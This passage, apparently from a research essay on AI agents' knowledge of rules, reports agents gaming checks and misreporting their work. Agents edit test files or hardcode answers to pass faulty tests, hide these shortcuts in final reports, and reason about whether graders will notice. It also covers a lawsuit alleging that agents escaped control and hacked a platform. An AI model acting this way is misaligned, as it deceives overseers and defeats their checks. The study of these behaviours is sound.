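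Under the Code, anyone who acts knowingly also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. A prosecutor who can prove knowledge therefore doesn't have to prove that the offender gave the risk any thought. The phrase "consciously disregards" might seem to demand more, since it suggests that the offender considered the risk and set it aside, which would be close to Zimmerman's idea of acting despite a belief.

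This is weaker support than it seems for the view that knowledge aggravates blame whatever it caused. Juries can often work out what a defendant knew, but hardly ever whether a particular thought made a difference, so legislators have a practical reason to leave that question out. The rules are also written for defendants who could have acted on what they knew. Movements during sleep, for example, are not voluntary acts under the Code, so a sleepwalker has a defense whatever they knew.

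### Knowing at the time of the act

The guilty mental state also has to coincide with the act. Learning about a rule an hour after breaking it does not turn the breach into a knowing one. Courts sometimes treat an act as continuing until the mental state arises. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, an English case from the late 1960s, a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by accident, and then refused for a while to move it. The court upheld his conviction for assault because it treated keeping the car there as part of one continuing act, and he knew what he was doing by the end of it.

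Some American textbooks state a stronger requirement, that the guilty mental state must set the act in motion. That makes sense for purpose and explains why Bill's plan to murder Vic doesn't make it murder when he shoots what he takes to be a deer. It can't be literally right for knowledge, because the campaigner's awareness of the guard doesn't cause the bombing. For knowledge, coinciding with the act has to mean that the person has the knowledge when they act.

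Timing could matter a lot for the folder agent. Suppose the "forbidden" pattern appears when the model reads its instructions, fades, and returns only while the agent is writing its report. The agent would then have knowingly concealed that it read the folder, but it would not have knowingly broken the rule by reading it unless it still had the prohibition in some usable form when it opened the folder, as people know their own address without thinking about it.

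### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

Under the Code, a person can normally be guilty of an offense without knowing that their conduct is a crime. The narrow exceptions cover people who had no reasonable access to the law because it was unpublished, and people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong.

A private rule can be one of the facts that an offender must know to be guilty. The Code's trespass offense, for example, applies to someone who enters a building knowing that they have no permission. A person who walks past a "no entry" sign can be guilty without having heard of trespass law. Similarly, the operator's ban is a fact about the folder, not a statement of law. A probe that finds the ban represented in an agent's activations has not shown that the agent also represents unauthorized access to a computer as a crime.

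Knowledge of the law does matter when an offense requires a *wilful* breach. Under the Code, acting knowingly is enough for wilfulness unless the legislature meant to require more, as it did for federal tax crimes. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns and later told a jury he had come to believe that wages were not income. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that he knew of his legal duty and intentionally violated it. A sincere misunderstanding of that duty was a defense even if unreasonable, although jurors could treat its unreasonableness as evidence that it wasn't sincere.

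Cheek also believed that the tax laws were unconstitutional. This didn't help him, because someone who has studied a law and concluded that it is invalid knows what it requires. AI agents can make both kinds of mistake. Many agents in Lee and colleagues' workplace tests wrongly thought an exception covered their act, much as Cheek misunderstood what counted as income. An agent that registers the prohibition but decides it isn't binding is more like Cheek when he rejected the tax laws, and it can't use misunderstanding as a defense.

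Even when an offence must be wilful, the offender's knowledge of the law doesn't have to influence the decision. A taxpayer who knows what he owes and spends the money on a boat instead of paying has broken the law wilfully, even if he never hesitated.

*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned what a defendant must believe to be liable under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against knowingly submitting false claims for government money. Whistleblowers alleged that pharmacy chains had overstated their "usual and customary" prices by leaving out widely available discounts. A lower court ruled for the companies because their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of that phrase, whatever they had thought at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning and held that whether the companies acted knowingly depended on what they believed when they submitted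 the claims, not on a defense their lawyers thought of later.

If courts ever applied this rule to AI systems, activations recorded during the act would be better evidence than explanations given afterwards. A model asked later about the folder can easily produce a plausible interpretation of its instructions that played no part in the original run. The activations might show that the model represented the folder as forbidden throughout the run. A court would still need a reason to treat that pattern of activations as a belief.

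### Knowing better and being unable to comply

The insanity defense has forced lawyers to consider people who could not control their conduct despite what they knew. In 1843, Daniel M'Naghten killed the British prime minister's secretary while suffering from delusions of persecution. A jury acquitted him, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that the defense required a disease of the mind that kept the accused from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Someone who knew both had no defense, even if he was unable to act on that knowledge.

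The Model Penal Code also excuses people who, because of mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity to conform their conduct to the law. It replaces "know" with "appreciate", so it could excuse a defendant who can say that killing is wrong but doesn't really grasp it. But an abnormality shown only by repeated crime or other antisocial conduct does not count as a mental disease or defect, so the Code gives little help to most people with psychopathy.

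Supporters of the broader test think punishing people for what they couldn't help is unfair and useless as a deterrent. Opponents reply that psychiatrists can't reliably distinguish an impulse a person could not resist from one the person did not resist. Opponents gained support after a jury acquitted John Hinckley in 1982 of shooting President Reagan. Congress removed the conformity test from federal law two years later, and several states dropped it too.

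The two tests can give different results when an offender's knowledge did not affect the act. If the folder agent's pattern amounts to knowledge that the act is wrong but could never stop the agent, the agent would be guilty under the M'Naghten test and might have an excuse under the Code's. The Code's test concerns whether people can act on what they appreciate, so if the pattern could have stopped the agent but made no difference on this occasion, the agent would have no excuse under either test.

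Some courts have asked whether the accused would have committed the crime with a policeman at his elbow. Researchers could run a similar test on an AI agent by telling it that the operator is watching and then repeating the job, so the practical objection to the conformity test is less serious for software. The defense also requires that the incapacity come from a disease or defect, which is harder to apply to a trained network because there is no agreed way to tell which of its features are defects and which are just its character.

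### Knowledge that nobody had in mind

The law sometimes treats people as knowing things they did not know. Under the Code, someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. This rule stops people from escaping liability through *wilful blindness*, the lawyers' term for avoiding confirmation of what one suspects.

The Supreme Court set a stricter test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court required that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. On this test, the suspicion that stands in for knowledge has to influence what the person does, since it is why they avoid finding out. Wilful blindness is therefore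 a poor precedent for basing blame on awareness that did not affect the offender's conduct.

Companies raise a different problem because their knowledge is spread among employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several checks for smaller amounts. The bank should have reported these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of what the reporting rules required, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up their work and should not be able to plead ignorance because they also divided up the information.

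Critics object that pieces of innocent knowledge don't add up to a guilty mind. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 law review article that the doctrine rests on a misreading of the case, which also included evidence that the bank had deliberately avoided learning about its duties. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove knowledge under the False Claims Act by adding up what different employees knew, and wanted evidence that at least one person had the required state of mind.

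The dispute resembles the one over information that stays in one part of an AI system. If one part of the folder agent's network represents "this is the answers folder" and another represents "the answers folder is forbidden", someone could add these together and say that the system knew. But if nothing in the network combined them, no part of it had the information needed to stop. The argument for holding the bank responsible anyway is that it could have arranged for its tellers and compliance staff to talk. An agent usually can't rearrange its own network, so this argument supports holding the developer responsible.

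### Legal tests for AI systems

Several scholars have proposed ways to deal with harm from systems that the law doesn't recognize as having minds. A model's internal representations could be more useful under some of these proposals than others.

Mukherjee and Chang would use the system's operation as evidence about the people behind it. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, and the agents can't be defendants. Mukherjee and Chang would use how the system pursued its goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. They would then trace how each person's choices contributed.

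Although these characteristics are defined as observable, a system's representation of "this material is copyrighted" could help show what the system predicted, but it would show much less about the user. The system's foresight is a good substitute for a person's only if that person knew, or should have found out, that the system was making such predictions.

The proposal in Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, relies entirely on behavior. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (whether it starts things unprompted), persistence over time, and coherence. The average,

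(P + F + V + T + C) ÷ 5,

places it on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system like the folder agent scores 3 on everything except foresight, where it scores 2. Its average is 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8, which puts it at level 2. If it also hides what it has done, its foresight and coherence might both rise to 4. The average is then 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4, or level 3.

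An idle pattern could not change the test's score, because it doesn't affect behavior. That is reasonable for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but the test doesn't measure whether a system knew about any particular rule. Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal that still needs validation and warn that systems might behave differently during evaluation.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), would mostly avoid the question of AI mental states. They would hold AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and make the people and companies who build or use them responsible for meeting those standards. Otherwise a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing an employee with software. A claimant would then not have to prove anything about a model's representations, though these could still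 be evidence that a developer had an easy way to detect trouble and didn't use it.

One objection is that some acts are wrong only because of the intention behind them. Ashton and Franklin cite deception and business practices meant to drive out competitors, and argue that refusing to find intent in algorithms would leave some laws unenforceable. Ayres and Balkin can answer that the law could presume that a system intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. But this gives up the distinction between purpose and foresight. An agent that makes copied figures look like honest estimates is doing something different from one that reports them carelessly, even if both foreseeably mislead the operator. Representations that helped to produce the disguise would be good evidence of purpose.

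In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to obey a core set of laws and refuse instructions to break them. The law could give such agents duties without giving them rights or full legal personhood. A model's representations would be most useful for testing this design, because a developer has to find out whether the agent recognizes illegal acts and whether recognizing them stops it. The design would fail if the agent recognized that an act was illegal but did it anyway, and a probe could help only with detecting the recognition.

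Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, attributes all the intention to the people who chose the objective the system learned to pursue, chose its training data, deployed it, prompted it and decided how to monitor it. Hilbert would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. But choosing next-token prediction as a training objective is very different from intending an agent to read forbidden files, so in most hard cases responsibility would depend almost entirely on foreseeability. A representation found inside the model would then matter mainly because of what those people learned from it, and when.

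### What a model's awareness could mean for its developer

California's suit against OpenAI gives courts a chance to consider some of these questions. On November 16, 2026, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July cyberattack in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models often acted destructively and deceptively to complete tasks, deliberately removed protections while testing them, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.

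According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

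These are still allegations. In late November, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). By early December there was no report of a ruling.

The knowledge at issue is the company's. California courts have generally not required proof of intent under the Unfair Competition Law, but knowledge can matter more to the state's other claim, public nuisance. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted their paint for use in homes. The words "ignored or missed" could therefore be important, because someone at OpenAI could have ignored a warning only after noticing it. If nobody noticed, or if different employees each saw a harmless-looking piece, the state may have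 to rely on something like the collective-knowledge doctrine or argue that the company should have known.

A model's representations could help to prove what a developer knew if its staff had seen them before the violation. Suppose a company's researchers find that its models register prohibitions on network access and access the network anyway. The researchers now have reason to expect more violations, and can't assume that clearer instructions will prevent them. This is true even if the models' awareness of the rule had no effect on their behavior. Such awareness may be especially damaging to the company, because it shows that recognizing a rule doesn't stop the model from breaking it.

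If a company's researchers first examine the model's activations after a break-in, they may learn what the model represented during the attack, but that doesn't show what the company knew beforehand. *SuperValu* concerns a different statute, but its reasoning applies here too, since a later discovery can't change what someone believed at the time. The finding could still support a negligence claim if the company already had the tool for examining activations and reasonable developers would have used it.

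A court could also try to attribute the model's awareness directly to the company. Courts often treat companies as knowing what their employees learn at work, and Hilbert describes a case in which a court allowed a claim that treated a provider of hiring software as an employer's agent. But that provider was a company, with people who could know things. If the model knows nothing in the legal sense, there is no knowledge to attribute to the company. Treating the developer as knowing every pattern that can be decoded from the model would also go further than the Bank of New England decision, because the bank's employees could have told someone what they knew.

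If courts relied on what developers actually knew, developers would also have a reason not to look inside their models. Wilful blindness only partly solves this, because it requires awareness of a high probability that the models represent a rule and break it, and a company that has never examined its models may not have that awareness. An objective standard works better because a court can ask whether a reasonable developer would have examined the models, given what they could do, and hold the company to that standard even if it never did.

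## How people judge humans and machines that knew the rule

Juries can rarely tell whether a particular thought affected what a defendant did. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing a story in which a character's mental state has no effect and asking people how responsible the character is.

### A wish that made no difference

*Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2005) used a story about a husband who discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend. On the flight home, hijackers order him to shoot the friend, and he does. In one version, he had already decided to kill the friend and feels no reluctance. In the other, he had decided to forgive the couple, and the order horrifies him. The two versions differ in *identification*, the degree to which someone endorses an act and wants to do it.

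In the first experiment, 72 students each read one version and rated how responsible the husband was for the death, on a scale from 1 to 7. The pressure on him also varied. Some students read that troops had surrounded the plane and that he had a chance of resisting. Others read that the hijackers were pointing four machine guns at him and would kill him, the friend and ten other passengers if he refused. Students held him more responsible when he wanted to kill the friend, and less responsible when the pressure was greater.

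Some philosophers objected that even a man facing four machine guns can refuse. Woolfolk and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 48 students, and added a version in which the hijackers inject the husband with a drug that makes people obey. He feels like a puppet as he watches his own hand raise the gun and fire. The researchers told the students to assume that the drug worked completely. The average ratings are below, with both experiments combined in the first two rows.

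| Pressure on the husband | He wanted to kill the friend | He did not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Some chance of resisting | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| Four machine guns | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

A separate group of students gave an average responsibility rating of 6.44 to a husband who killed his friend under no pressure. Students therefore held the drugged husband much less responsible, but they still rated him a point higher if he wanted the friend dead.

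This conflicts with the second step of the argument from actual causes, on which a fact can't make an agent more responsible for an act unless it helps explain the act. If the students accepted the story, they took into account a wish that had no influence on the shot. But they may not have fully accepted it. When other students rated how free the drugged husband was to do otherwise, their average was 1.98, not 1. Anyone who thinks the drug left him a little freedom could also think the wish made a difference.

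Woolfolk and colleagues suggest another possibility, that students were partly judging the husband for wanting the death, since he could control what he wanted. If so, the ratings combine blame for the wish with blame for the act. Hartman says something similar about people who want to blame the hunter who shoots his enemy by mistake.

The evidence is also thin, because only about eight students read each version in the second experiment. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova et al., 2018) reports that 20 research teams repeated 40 studies from the field, and about 70% of the results held up. That is a fairly good record, but a small study could still easily be wrong.

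Even if the result is right, it applies to idle awareness only by analogy. The experiment varied what the husband wanted, but in every version he knew he was killing his friend. Wanting a friend dead is also bad in itself, whereas registering that a folder is off limits is not.

### Knowledge without a motive

Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a character who knows his action will have a side effect but isn't motivated by it. A company chairman hears that a new program will increase profits and harm the environment. He replies that he cares only about the profits, and the program goes ahead. Of the participants, 82% thought the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was to *help* the environment, only 23% thought he helped it intentionally.

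The chairman's foresight doesn't influence his decision in either version, so he is in much the same position as the contractor who knew about the hospice. Participants apparently needed only this foresight to call a harm intentional, but they needed more to call a benefit intentional. However, some may have used "intentionally" just to condemn him. And since the chairman knows what will happen in both versions, the experiment can't show how much less they would have blamed him if he hadn't known.

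Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, varied what a fictional character knew. The 1,070 people in the final sample each read a short story online in which a person with a broken leg boards a full train and the character, who is either "Alex" or "you", stays seated. In half the versions the character is asleep. Each participant rated one statement, which said that the character ought to give up the seat, deserved blame or deserved forgiveness.

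Participants mostly agreed that the character ought to give up the seat, even when the character was asleep. But they blamed the sleeper less and forgave the sleeper more, and blame did not differ significantly whether the character was Alex or the participant. So people can think someone failed to do what they ought to have done and still excuse them because they didn't know the facts.

A sleeping passenger also can't stand up, so the story changes the character's control as well as their knowledge, and participants may have been excusing the lack of control. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues reply that the passenger is unable to act only because they are asleep, so the excuse still depends on a fact about awareness, but this doesn't separate the two explanations. A better comparison would be a passenger who is awake but reading, with their back to the door. The study is also about knowing facts,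 since everyone in the story knows the rule about giving up seats.

### Does the robot "really" know?

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) used a similar method to compare how people judge humans and machines. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The season is either dry, so that many people fall seriously ill, or rainy, so that nobody does. Each of 513 participants read one of the 12 combinations and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

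Knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. It accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. Knowing about the pollution increased blame for all three kinds of agent, though participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in most versions. Jarvis uses the fertilizer to grow more potatoes, and nothing in the story suggests that he hesitated because he knew about the pollution. People therefore seem willing to blame a robot for a foreseen side effect much as they would blame a human.

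Participants who said the robot knew might have meant it only loosely, as we might say that a thermostat knows the temperature. To check, Stuart and Kneer showed participants four statements together and asked how far they agreed with each: that Jarvis *knew* about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, *had information* about it and *was aware* of it. Participants who thought the robot only had information could have said so. But they didn't favor the weaker wordings any more for the robot than for the human or the company.

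This is some evidence that people think a robot can really know things, but it isn't very strong. Participants had read "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so they may just have been repeating it. Stuart and Kneer also acknowledge that people may have imagined a much more advanced and humanlike machine than any that existed. They propose repeating the experiment with a plainer description of the AI.

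Unexpectedly, when Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants blamed the robot less if people fell ill than if nobody did. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it may not be real. If it is, one explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. A real effect would be a problem for anyone who hopes to use blame as feedback for AI systems, because a system would get milder feedback when people were harmed.

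### Who decided to break the rule

Jarvis chose the fertilizer himself, but AI systems often act on instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies, with British and American participants, about an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee what would happen.

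In the first study, with 50 participants, a user tells the AI to make money and the AI chooses to do it by hacking. The AI's average blame score was 78 and the user's was 45. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied who chose the goal and the method. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI's score fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the scores were 73 and 49, much the same as when it chose only the method.

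Participants also rated the AI's foresight at 52 when it was following an order to hack and at 69 when the hacking was its own idea, although it did the same thing to the same accounts. The difference disappeared in a later study that added a developer to the story, but the first result still suggests that people may infer what a system knew from how independent it seems. Measuring the system's activations could correct this inference.

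The third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who hacked on the AI's orders received a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that hacked on a human's orders. When the hacker had chosen the method, the ratings were 94 for the human and 74 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado think people blame the AI less because they see it as less able to refuse. If they are right, people who doubt that the folder agent could have resisted the pressure may blame it less for outweighed awareness.

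The fourth study is relevant to the worry that the law could reward developers for not looking inside their models. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants gave the two developers similar scores for blame and causation, so not running the tests had no clear benefit for the developer. But the user ordered the hacking only in the first version, which may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer who knew.

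### Fault without knowledge

A study of medical decisions found much less evidence that knowledge matters to people. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave language models questions that Chan and colleagues had put to people in 2024. In the questions, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which can damage the kidneys. This patient either knew about the risk, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way to find out.

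Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models in 19 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether it would be the patient's own fault if the kidney went to the other patient because of the harmful habit. The average rating fell from 3.82 when the patient had known the risk to 1.45 when the patient had no access to the information. The average rating of the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08.

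The human averages varied little across the three levels of knowledge, by at most 0.61 points for fault and 0.41 for the kidney failure. Chan and colleagues reported that neither difference was significant. People also gave higher ratings overall, averaging 4.84 for fault.

The models distinguished little between a patient who knew and one who could easily have found out, which is roughly what a capacity theorist would recommend. They also treated a patient who had been falsely reassured, whether by a person or an AI, much like one with no information.

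Knowledge made a large difference to how people assigned blame for the polluted groundwater, but very little difference in the kidney case. One possible reason is that the patient harmed only themselves, so their ignorance didn't bear on whether they had shown disregard for anyone else. Participants may also have found it hard to believe that a smoker didn't know smoking was unhealthy, whatever the story said about kidneys. Or they may have been thinking about which patient deserved the kidney more, rather than what either had known. The study can't separate these explanations, and it concerns knowledge of a risk, not of a rule.

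The models' answers don't show which approach is right either. But they suggest that if companies used language models to review incidents, what the wrongdoer knew might count for more than it would with a human panel.

### If people knew what was inside the model

None of these experiments told participants what researchers had found inside a model. The closest was the fifth study by Carro and Lagnado, which divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool slightly more than the language model (79 versus 70). But they learned only how the system divided its work, not whether any part of it represented that hacking was forbidden.

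Experimenters could test this directly by giving each of four groups a different version of the answers folder case and asking how much blame the agent, the operator and the developer deserve. The important comparison would be between idle awareness and no awareness. The experimenters would also have to ask whether participants believed that the pattern had no effect, since some people may assume that anything a system "knows" must influence it somehow.

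The wording would also need care, because readers may interpret Anthropic's statement that its model "is aware" of breaking rules differently from a statement that a probe recovered the prohibition. Stuart and Kneer found that people accepted "was aware" and "had information" to similar degrees for a robot, but didn't test whether a report's wording changes how much people blame the robot.

Experiments like these can show how jurors, customers and voters are likely to react to such a report. They can also test whether everyone finds it obvious, as is sometimes claimed, that the contractor who knew about the hospice is more to blame. Stuart and Kneer add that if people widely blame machines, that practice will eventually matter morally and legally, even if it rests on a mistake.

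Someone who agrees with Keshet that language models never choose anything can accept all these results and still conclude that the participants who blamed the robot were wrong. The results matter more to philosophers who think, like P. F. Strawson, that a theory of responsibility should start from our everyday practice of holding one another responsible. For them, a theory that conflicts with most people's considered judgments has a problem.

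Nichols and Knobe found that people's answers about responsibility depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Asked in the abstract, most people say that nobody could be responsible if earlier causes determined everything we do. They are much more willing to hold someone responsible when the question stirs their emotions, as a story about a man shooting his wife's lover probably does. We would need a reason to trust one set of answers over the other, and collecting more answers wouldn't provide one.

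## Finding out whether a model registered the prohibition

Participants in the fertilizer study read in the story that Jarvis knew about the pollution. With a real AI agent, investigators have to infer what it knew from what it wrote during the task, its answers to later questions, or its activations. Any of these can make the agent seem more or less aware than it was.

### What agents write while they cheat

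Much of the evidence comes from studies of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) studied it using theories from criminology. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task was to convert temperatures with the usual formula, which gives 212 °F for 100 °C, but a test expected 210 °F. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task was accepted when all the tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or rewrote its own code to satisfy the faulty test.

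Two Claude models never cheated, while five other models cheated in 467 of their 600 runs. Two language models then read the reasoning, code and final report from each of these runs, and Ozer and Nti counted a finding only when both models agreed on it.

| Model | Cheating runs | Recognized the conflict | Called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating | Explained the conflict clearly to the user |
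|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 35% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 42% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 57% | 84% |
| All five | 467 | 97% | 34% | 30% |

The 97% figure measures awareness of a conflict between two instructions, which is less than awareness of breaking a rule. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." It had noticed the conflict but wrongly decided that the tests took priority. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority and that they could leave the faulty test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. The original instructions had left some room for doubt, except in the 27 runs where agents edited the test file after being told not to.

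The 34% that called their approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating seem closer to knowing it was wrong. Even this may overstate what they knew, since programmers also use "hack" for a clumsy but legitimate fix.

Thoughts about getting caught are better evidence that an agent expected someone to object. In 35% of the cheating runs, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. A GPT-5.6 agent wondered whether the grader would catch a special case it planned to add, then described the special case to the user as an "expected 100°C compatibility value". But Kimi K3 at least partly disclosed what it had done in every cheating run. Recognizing a conflict and hiding it are separate behaviors, so neither a misleading report nor an honest one is a reliable test of awareness.

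What an agent writes also depends on the prompt. Some runs included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. With the note, the share of cheating runs that included reasoning about detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. Neither model cheated significantly less with the note.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, studied optional cheating. Their agents had to write programs to make predictions from data, and a flaw in the data made a shortcut possible. For instance, the same users or devices might appear in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up an answer instead of learning to predict it. Its score would be high but would drop sharply on new data. Two judge models both classified 681 runs as cheating, and a third sorted those runs by what the agents had written about their methods.

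The agent showed at least some awareness in 92.4% of the runs, but it explicitly questioned whether the method was valid in only 16.6%. In 42.7%, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy, and in 33.0%, it mentioned only general worries, such as whether the program would work on new data. An agent that presents its shortcut as a success in the final report may not have known that anyone would object.

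Half of the agents also had a rule telling them not to rely on flaws like these. The rule reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues looked at 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent cheated both with and without the rule. The agents expressed explicit doubts about validity in 9.7% of the runs without the rule and 26.5% of those with it. So stating the rule made these agents more likely to write that their method was invalid, but they still submitted it. Their awareness may have had no effect on what they did, or other considerations may have outweighed it. Some agents may also have just been repeating the rule's vocabulary.

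Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, argue that cheating like this is usually deliberate. They hid shortcuts in text versions of games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, including files that contained the solution, and used software to detect when agents took them. Some agents restated the rules in their reasoning and dismissed legitimate ways to win before they cheated, which suggests they weren't making a beginner's mistake, such as putting a large disk on a small one. Once an agent had used a shortcut, it almost always used it again in later games.

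This is good evidence that the agents didn't act by accident, but weaker evidence that they knew they were breaking a rule, because someone who believes they're allowed to open a file will also keep opening it. In the main benchmark, the instructions didn't say whether agents could read other files. Roth and colleagues accept that intent can't always be determined, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weaker model may trigger a bug without meaning to.

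### Asking the model about it later

Another approach is to ask the model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models that had exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with a task's setup disavowed such strategies when asked about them. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted and seemed not to share those goals.

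*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) turns this into a measurement. It tests agents under pressure to meet performance targets, and then asks the same model, in a separate session, to judge what it did. The "self-aware misalignment rate" is

runs that the model itself judged unethical ÷ all runs that contained serious misconduct

For Grok-4.20, this was 46 ÷ 49, or 93.9%. Seven of the eleven models with any serious misconduct scored at least 82%.

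These results show that a model can recognize the violation when asked, but not that it recognized the violation during the task. The judging session uses a different instance of the model, which sees the whole act and has no targets to meet. The office agents that booked the spa session could also recognize the danger when asked about it. This evidence might be enough for a capacity theorist, because it suggests that the agent could have known better, but a volitionist needs to know what the agent believed when it acted.

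Asking a model whether it knew about a prohibition can also make it aware of the prohibition for the first time. Anthropic sometimes asks a model at the end of a conversation how likely it is that the conversation was a test, but warns that the answer may overestimate what the model suspected earlier, because the question may prompt it to think more carefully. Similarly, if an operator asks the folder agent, "Did you know you weren't supposed to read that?", the agent may look back through its instructions, find the prohibition and say yes. The answer can also understate what the agent knew, since an agent that hid the copying in its report might hide it again when asked.

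Questioning a model beforehand is no more reliable. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 200 hypothetical dilemmas, and it rejected the shortcut in all of them. When they asked it to imagine having human impulses, it often cited honesty or harm to others. It then cheated in 86% of the programming runs.

### Three tools for reading activations

Activations come from the act itself, so they avoid the problem of hindsight. But every method of interpreting them adds assumptions.

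A probe looks for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. One simple kind of probe uses the difference between two averages:

v = (average of h when the concept is present) − (average of h when it is absent)

Here h is the model's activations, and a new activation scores highly if it points in direction v. Anthropic built probes like this to detect a model's awareness that it is being graded. It compared activations on a short sentence about an assistant writing code with activations on versions that also mentioned that someone would grade the code. A probe can miss anything that researchers didn't think to look for.

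A *sparse autoencoder* finds patterns without labeled examples. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ and the offset b stay fixed after training. The numbers f₁ to fₙ, none of them negative, record how strongly each direction is present in this particular activation, and nearly all of them are zero. In a common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, where ĥ is the sum on the right-hand side above:

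‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalizes an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes using too many directions, with λ setting the balance. Each direction is called a *feature*. Researchers name features by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly and the words they make more likely. A name like "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" is therefore an interpretation, and the feature may also respond to other things. Some concepts may have no feature.

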